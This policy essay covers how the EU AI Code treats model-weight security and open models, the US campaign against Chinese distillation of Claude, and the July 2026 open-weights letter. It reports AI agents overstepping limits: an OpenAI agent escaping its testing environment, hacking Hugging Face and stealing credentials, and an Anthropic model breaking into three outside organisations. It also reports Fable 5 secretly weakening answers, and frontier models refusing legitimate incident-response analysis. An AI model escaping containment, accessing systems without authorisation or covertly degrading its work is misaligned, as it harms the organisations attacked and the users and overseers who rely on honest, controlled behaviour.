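Two clauses in Commitment 6 limit the duty. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The developer of any other model must keep protecting it "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

Suppose a single test measures capability out of 100, and the best downloadable model scores 65. Three companies then finish new models, all with systemic risk. Alder is closed and scores 90. Birch scores 80, and its developer plans to publish it. Cedar is closed and scores 70.

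| Model | Score | Before Birch's release | After Birch's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | Duty applies | Duty applies |
| Birch | 80 | Duty applies | Duty over, because the weights are public |
| Cedar | 70 | Duty applies | Exempt, because Birch is better |

Cedar's developer no longer has the duty, though it did nothing itself, because anyone who might have stolen Cedar can now download a better model. If Birch's developer later publishes a version that scores 95, Alder becomes exempt too. A closed model that scored exactly 80 would stay under the duty after Birch's first release, because it would be equal to Birch rather than inferior to it.

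The Code compares the models' capabilities, which matter more to a thief than the training computation that the American rule compared.

This design removes much of the basis for the critics' spillover claim as it applies to security. Publishing the weights is one of the two ways to end the duty, so nobody can cite Commitment 6 as a reason to forbid publication. The design also helps start-ups enter the market, because a start-up whose closed model is less capable than the best open one has no obligations under this commitment. As long as open models remain less capable than the leading closed ones, the lasting burden falls on the developers of those closed models, which are some of the richest companies in the industry.

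The wording has some odd results. It doesn't require that the developer publish the model, so, read literally, the duty to protect Alder would end if a thief posted it online. There would be little left to protect by then, but every closed model weaker than Alder would also become exempt. The exemption also lifts the whole commitment, including the requirement for sandboxes. Once Birch is public, theft of Cedar may no longer matter, but a Cedar agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers can still do damage.

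### How to tell which model is better

Real models are stronger in some subjects than in others. Suppose Cedar trails Birch in most subjects but is much better at finding flaws in software. Someone who stole Cedar would then gain a hacking tool that nobody can download. If "inferior" means worse overall, Cedar is exempt, but if it means worse in every dangerous respect, the duty still applies. Commitment 6 doesn't settle which meaning is correct, though the second fits the Code better because, under its recitals, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

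The security exemption has no detailed test for comparing models, and the required contents of a signatory's report to the AI Office include no justification for using it. The Code does have such a test for a different exemption, which lets a signatory skip some evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The model must score no higher, apart from negligible differences, on benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk, with a margin for uncertainty, and the signatory must justify the claim in its report.

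According to the glossary, these comparisons apply to individual versions of a model. Early in training, even a model that will eventually lead is worse than the best open model, so the duty begins only once it surpasses that model. The developer would need to have its defences ready by then and could easily misjudge the date. Open models also improve after release as other people fine-tune them, so a closed model could become exempt because of a modified open model that the closed model's developer has never tested.

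### The cost of taking the lead

The fixed-cost problem returns when a newcomer becomes a serious competitor. In the first section's invented example, the $100 million developer would pay nothing for the Code's security commitment while its closed model trailed the best open one. In the year it pulled ahead, it would have to spend half its budget on security, while the $10 billion incumbent would have been spending half a percent all along.

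The Code eases this burden by letting developers phase in their defences as a model's capabilities grow. The newcomer could also publish its weights, which would end the duty but give away its main product. A developer that planned to publish from the start has to guard the weights only from when the model matches the best open model until its release. That could still mean paying for a security programme it would use for a few months.

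The Code's allowances for small and medium-sized companies don't reduce the cost of meeting its security requirement. These companies may put less detail in their reports, give one board member the job of a risk committee, and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. Commitment 6 and its appendix don't lower the security requirement for them.

Leading laboratories can also raise the standard through the defences they adopt. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. If the largest developers adopt expensive defences, a newcomer will find it harder to argue that cheaper ones are appropriate, much as it would have under SB 1047.

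The number of companies affected depends on a threshold that the drafters already thought was becoming outdated. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. For Commitment 6, the exemption limits this problem fairly well because its cutoff rises as the best open model improves, but the other systemic-risk duties have no such exemption.

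### What open developers still owe

Those other duties matter more to open developers than the security commitment does. Signatories may release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and its safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Open-weight models have difficulty meeting that standard because users can cheaply train the safeguards out. The remedies for unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights. The Code also lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safety measure. The Act's exemption from documentation duties for free and open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk.

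The Code is easier on open developers in a few places. They can give outside evaluators the required access by publishing the weights, and the Code's suggestion that developers monitor a model's hidden reasoning applies only to closed models.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft, focused on these wider duties and didn't discuss protecting weights. The company, which hosts open models, objected to the list of risks that every covered developer had to assess. It accepted large-scale cyberattacks as concrete and measurable, but argued that the science on weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control was too immature for anyone to prove they had been careful. It wrote that rich, secretive companies could still produce some loosely relevant test results, while small open developers who depended on shared science could not. It also doubted the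 estimate of 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were increasingly building leading systems with the help of open models.

The final Code kept all four risks. Hugging Face had considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, a judgement that now looks mistaken. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The complaint about cost doesn't depend on that judgement, because a risk can be real even if the accepted way to test for it doesn't exist yet or is too expensive for a small laboratory.

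So the political part of the spillover claim has some merit as a criticism of the Code as a whole. As under SB 1047, a cautious company might keep its weights closed because it can't show that a modified copy would be safe, but the security commitment doesn't add to that pressure.

### Mistral signed and Meta refused

The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with much smaller companies such as Pleias. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. No Chinese developer appears on the list, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Companies that haven't signed still have to follow the Act if they offer such models in the EU. The American government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

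The split between signatories and non-signatories only partly matches the divide between closed and open developers that the critics would predict. Mistral, which has built much of its reputation on open weights, signed the whole Code, and so did IBM, another defender of open source. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and chose to meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means. At least one frontier developer therefore found the chapter with the security commitment the most acceptable part of the Code.

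### The first year of enforcement

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

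The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026). Some of the questions concerned copyright. On security, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the main aim was to learn how laboratories prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The security requests didn't go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

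OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Its questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The first companies known to face enforcement over security are therefore two leading closed developers, and signing the Code has not spared them scrutiny.

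In mid-2026 about 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100. With so few staff, the Office can't inspect every laboratory and has to rely heavily on developers' own accounts of their defences and of whether a model qualifies for the exemption.

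The law's reach is also disputed. Lawyers told Constantin's publication or its sources that the Act's research exemption puts the testing of models beyond the regulator's powers. If they are right, the security duty is weakest during the months before release, when a new model may be most valuable to a thief. Signatories to the Code have promised to protect their models throughout development, but other companies have not.

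## The campaign against distillation

The American export rule and the European code were both meant to protect model weights that developers keep private. In 2026 the leading American laboratories also wanted protection for their models' answers, which they sell to customers. A competitor can collect those answers and train its own model on them, which is one form of distillation. Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing this through tens of thousands of fake accounts and asked the government for help. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than in the earlier cases because a leading developer was complaining about named competitors, many of which publish their weights.

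### Teachers and students

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. At some point in a weather report, the teacher might give "rain" 70%, "snow" 20% and "fog" 10%. In the original technical sense of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all three figures. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the institute Ai2, traces this method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Someone who only buys access to a model normally gets just its finished text, so they would see "rain" but not the alternatives or their probabilities. A student can also learn from this text, but it needs more examples to pick up the same information.

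Companies routinely distil their own models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google used a larger model to teach Gemma 3. DeepSeek and Nvidia train separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then use them to teach a single student model. The student writes an answer and the specialists score every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team found that a version of this method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

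Someone who steals a model's weights has the complete model, whereas a distiller has only a large set of its answers. The distiller still needs its own model to train, as well as chips and skilled staff, and that model learns mostly about the subjects the distiller asked about.

Preventing distillation also requires different defences from preventing weight theft. RAND's plan restricts every route by which weights could leave a lab, but a lab that sells answers has to send those answers out. If an exchange averaged 10 kilobytes, 16 million exchanges would total 160 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop that would also stop the lab from serving its customers. Labs therefore have to protect outputs by checking their customers, which also burdens the honest ones.

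### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic said it identified the companies from technical records and, in some cases, with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

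OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, repeated the complaint in a memo, though he doubted that the copied abilities would hold up over time.

Anthropic then wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. In the letter, dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* noted that this was more than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic told the senators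 that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it was withholding from general release.

The figures grew again in September. The table combines Anthropic's February and June counts with the later ones from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Published | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
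|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
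| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ and Alibaba's two overlap, so the counts don't add up to a meaningful total.

The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which lists distillation among seven kinds of harm, with others such as cyber operations, biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons. Anthropic argues that copying by a competitor is a security problem because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. This worry is fair for a model that can help with weapons or hacking, but the danger depends on what the student can do, however it learned. A Chinese lab that trained an equally capable model from scratch, without safeguards, would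 create the same risk.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said their campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok had run since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral, common technique and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

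### How much the copying helped

Anthropic's counts show how often the companies used its models, but not how much they learned from them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank alarmed by the practice, concedes that "convergence does not establish causation". The paper compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. If the campaigns began in late 2024, most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap then widened during them. They may have begun earlier, but these figures give little support to the idea that distillation closed the gap.

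For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well.

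In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert explains why the effect of distillation may be shrinking. Fairly early in post-training, a model learns to imitate good answers, typically to about a million prompts. A stronger model can supply those answers, which helps most when the student model is learning an unfamiliar subject. The long period of reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for a larger share of the final performance than it used to. Lambert also notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its answers.

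By that measure, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look like a small experiment. Alibaba's 151 million would be far more than one such set of answers requires, even if each coding task took many exchanges. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees with Lambert that the effect of distillation has been oversold, and doubts that cutting off the supply would greatly hamper Chinese labs. The investor Kevin Xu's blog, Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt China's independent labs more than its technology giants.

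The best test came in the autumn, when Anthropic tightened its defences. Its October update reported that distillers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest. In late November, a person familiar with Z.AI said that better safeguards were part of the reason the company had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had by then released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, which it says performs as well as models roughly three or four times the size. An anonymous account of a single delay is weak evidence, but it fits the temporary setback Xu described better than the claim that Chinese progress mainly depends on copying.

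### Checks on customers

Anthropic's own remedies began with stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. Honest students, researchers and founders therefore also have to prove who they are, though this is a modest burden.

A measure in June did more harm. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that changed the model's answers to suspected distillation requests. The model also limited its help with developing frontier models without telling users, according to Willison (2026). Researchers protested that anyone evaluating Fable might unknowingly be measuring a weakened version. Anthropic apologised, called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and began visibly sending suspect requests to an older model. Visible safeguards may be easier to probe and catch more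 innocent users. But a lawful competitor has a much stronger complaint if it pays for help and is secretly given worse help than if it is refused.

Since the end of August, Anthropic has also restricted how developers can edit long conversations that contain a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and that some developers will have to adjust their software. The restriction applies to all accounts on the two newest models, but only to accounts opened since 31 August on four older ones. A start-up founded in September therefore has to adapt to the restriction on those older models, while an established customer doesn't. Anthropic chose new accounts because it sees the most abuse there, but this creates a small barrier to entry.

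Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of benign requests. A customer that sends a million requests a day could still have several hundred benign ones blocked daily. Since 24 September, the company has charged for some blocked requests.

Labs also share reports of suspected distillation. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and the White House memo promised to give American companies information and help them coordinate, Security Management reported. Sharing makes sense because a distiller that loses access to one model will try the next. But a small company that one lab wrongly reports could lose access to several leading models at once, and the firms exchanging the reports may be its competitors. Anthropic's February post announcing the sharing did not mention a way to appeal. An outside body that could hear appeals quickly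 would address much of this objection.

### Trade measures and sanctions

Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune, so officials looked for other tools. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones and promised to look into them within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time, so it was unclear what Bessent's promise would involve.

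Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitment, AsiaOne reported.

Distillation is not illegal. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating it as theft could in practice restrict open weights, including models that developers had built independently. A model's ancestry is often hard to define. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a common sequence in which a developer uses a GPT model to create training data for a small tool that extracts text from documents. The tool then produces data for a third model, which the developer trains from scratch. Lambert asks whether that third model counts as distilled from GPT. Faced with that uncertainty, an open-source contributor without a lawyer may give up the project.

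*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not used the Entity List, its export blacklist, to punish distillation. Congress had focused on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would ban a list of Chinese models from the Defense Department, along with any model substantially derived from them through fine-tuning or distillation.

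These bills would do little about the fake accounts and would mainly affect American companies that lawfully use Chinese open weights. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. Depending on how officials interpreted "substantially derived", a rule aimed at China could exclude American models, including open ones, from defence contracts.

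The chip rule of 19 November puts pressure on the Chinese companies themselves. The Business Times reports that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. That would also slow the supply of open models to users elsewhere. The rule restricts computing whether or not a company has distilled anything.

### Lambert's charge of capture

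In *6 months to live for open models*, published on 12 July, Lambert (2026) called the dispute over distillation "largely a regulatory capture campaign" because the available remedies would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. He thought that Anthropic was in effect seeking a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, and that this would ruin the American businesses that run and adapt them. He wrote that if Anthropic could build technology as powerful as it claimed, it should be able to secure its own service, and that the government should leave enforcement to the labs until Anthropic explained why it couldn't.

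His accusation doesn't require bad faith. He allowed that the campaign might have begun with a genuine business concern, and he didn't blame Anthropic's employees, who could easily accept a culture of extra safety when many of them were on their way to becoming very rich. This resembles Yandle's story of the Baptist and the bootlegger, but with the moral and financial motives inside one company. WIRED reported that other researchers made a similar charge about the Alibaba letter, arguing that a ban would send thousands of American businesses to Anthropic's products. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, replied that none of the state legislation the company had endorsed specifically targeted open models.

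Lambert has an interest too, since he has worked on open models that learned partly from closed ones. The benefit to Anthropic doesn't establish capture by itself. Lambert's argument about enforcement is stronger. By October, before Congress had passed either procurement measure, Anthropic's own safeguards had reduced the available data by at least 90%. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, suggested that such defences made government intervention less necessary.

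The same results help explain why Anthropic hadn't acted sooner. The defences reduced its revenue, required engineering work and inconvenienced some legitimate customers. A company would naturally prefer that the government take on some of that burden.

### Training on other people's work

The February accusations also revived copyright complaints against AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. The labs had trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and now objected when others trained on their models' outputs. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called the resulting schadenfreude "not misplaced". But Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, still considered free-riding a real problem. Training requires expensive chips, electricity and labour, and if the accusations are true, developers of open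 models have relied on work that closed developers paid for.

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission. The labs have seldom enforced these terms. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Interconnects argues that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have probably done some of this too. Strict enforcement would therefore affect many American developers, while Chinese companies beyond the reach of American courts would probably continue distilling.

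An American start-up may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but not directly from Claude, even if the Chinese model learned from Claude. Sequoia calls lawful training on American frontier models the "missing direct route". Selling training licences to vetted American and allied companies would provide that route and give China little that it can't already get. Concern about China is therefore a poor reason to withhold such licences. A lab is entitled to refuse them, but it would mostly be protecting its business, not security.

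### Amodei's answer

In July, during a dispute over an open letter on open weights, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the accusation that the company wanted to ban them. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Chip controls are meant to prevent this, and distillation weakens them because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. In his view, distillation can't put China ahead, but it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. He wrote that publishing the weights was "far less relevant" than the state backing for the operations, since a model trained in secret for the Chinese army could be more dangerous than one that anyone can download.

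This is a coherent reason to oppose distillation without opposing open models. It supports remedies aimed at chips and fraudulent access, but not a ban on American companies using a Chinese model that is already public. Amodei said such bans would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing his main concerns.

The argument is weaker on open release and on state backing. In February Anthropic had warned that the danger "multiplies" if developers publish distilled models, so open release was part of its case against distillation. Amodei does count the misuse of open models as a secondary concern, which makes the two statements compatible, but critics had some reason to read the February post as an argument against open weights. On state backing, the documents Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct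 companies to copy American models. Anthropic's account records can connect a campaign to a company's staff, but they don't show who ordered it.

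## The open-weights letter of July 2026

The open letter that Amodei answered in July 2026 challenged the assumption behind lab security. In it, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies argued that relying only on closed models is also dangerous, and that published weights help people defend computer systems. They released the letter eight days after a Chinese company unveiled an open-weight model called Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were discussing whether to restrict such models.

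### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the largest open-weight language model so far, at 2.7 trillion parameters. Within days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run the model.

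On that date the programmer Simon Willison counted seven providers selling access to K3, most of them at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5, so at those prices K3 cost 30% as much per token. Under the licence terms Willison (2026) quoted, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially.

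Some American officials had wanted to act against Chinese open models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea of acting against Chinese models.

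A source close to the administration also told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If accurate, this is the most direct evidence for the influence claim in any of the cases so far. But the source was anonymous and named no lab, and "allies" could mean almost anyone who worries about China or AI risk. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote under his own name that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

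The administration's public position was narrower. In the week of the letter, Michael Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology this way. The accusation was hard to check. Lambert doubted that the timing allowed such copying, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported no evidence that K3 had learned from Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos.

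### A list that kept growing

Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on 24 July in his first post on X. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in an early version, Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and the copy Microsoft later posted lists about 270. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

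Much of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made the usual economic case for open weights. The signatories added that customers could save money by using cheap models for easy jobs. They asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace.

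The letter did not mention China, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese models. On distillation, it called for targeted legal action against unlawful copying and opposed sweeping limits on the technique. That wording probably made the letter easier for OpenAI to sign, since OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation.

### Breaches and single points of failure

The letter's security argument starts from the claim that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The point about breaches repeats Zuckerberg's 2024 argument and has the same weakness, since publishing a model gives everyone what a thief would have stolen. It is a stronger argument against a government whose plan depends on attackers never getting a particular model, because a single theft would defeat that plan.

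The signatories also warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". Such a failure had occurred six weeks earlier, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order came three days after Fable's launch and followed a disagreement over a way round the model's safeguards. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, by the security engineer Provos (2026), says Amazon researchers had used it to obtain one demonstration of an attack and findings on several known, minor software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce the same findings.

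An order to a single company could not have switched off a model that customers were already running on their own machines. Customers can reduce the risk by using several closed suppliers, but if those suppliers are all American, the US government might restrict them all at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The claim that defenders need open models had an unusually direct test that month. On 16 July, eight days before the letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, stolen credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events.

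Hugging Face's staff first tried using frontier models over the internet. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house.

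The attacker was the OpenAI agent that had escaped its testing environment, but Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July. The incident fits the letter's warning about failures that outsiders cannot detect, since Hugging Face could not tell whose model was responsible. It also supports the case for lab security, because better containment at a closed lab would have prevented the attack.

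OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders access to models with strong hacking skills. Such programmes partly address the complaint about refusals. But a company that has not applied before an attack may lose hours, and it would still have to send confidential data to a supplier. SC Media quotes a practitioner who still used an older Claude model for security work because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

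Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson from the incident than some of the people who cite it. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business is hosting open models, and it had the hardware to run a large one, which many victims would not have. The model it needed was good at reading logs and attack code but much weaker than frontier models at hacking. The incident therefore supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but provides much less evidence about whether anyone should publish a stronger one.

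### Mythos behind a gate

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic took the opposite approach and withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

RUSI traces this kind of staged release back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and accepts that there are reasonable arguments for it. Its complaint is about accountability: who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. These questions also affect competition, because a small security firm without access has to compete with rivals that have it. RUSI also worries that the government could capture the labs, the reverse of the usual charge. When labs negotiate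 over access one by one, without a common standard, the government can more easily dictate whom each of them serves.

How much the restriction achieved depends on how soon others caught up. Provos reports that he reproduced Mythos-style findings with older Claude models and with GLM 5.1, using software he had written to organise the work. He concludes that finding flaws depends more on that software than on any one model. But an expert who builds his own tools can get far more from a model than a beginner can, and the restriction was partly meant to keep Mythos's capabilities from beginners.

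By September, an American frontier developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). On that evidence, the restriction gave defenders about five months. Provos cites a Verizon report in which companies had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days. Five months is plenty of time for a company that patches at that pace, but many companies never finish.

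### How far open models trail

There are several estimates of the gap between open and closed models. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited one from the research group Epoch AI. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports another, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a third in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten. The last row follows from the House committee's comparison with Mythos.

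| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Chinese models with the US frontier, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Leading open models with the best closed ones, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Scott Alexander | August 2026 | The best open model with the closed frontier | About 6 months |
| House committee | September 2026 | Zhipu's newest model with Mythos Preview, in building attacks | About 5 months |

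Epoch compared countries, which is nearly the same as comparing open and closed models now that most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The gap also varies by subject. K3 came close to the American frontier on many general tests, but a joint British and American evaluation published the day before the letter found that it was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. K3, which set off the alarm in Washington, was therefore not especially dangerous by that measure.

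The House committee wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its example implies a lead of about five months, which is within the British range. The lead looks shorter if one starts from June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength with strict safeguards. It looks longer if one includes models that labs keep for internal use. These unreleased models matter most for lab security, because a thief who stole one would gain abilities that nobody could download for months.

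### Amodei's three measures

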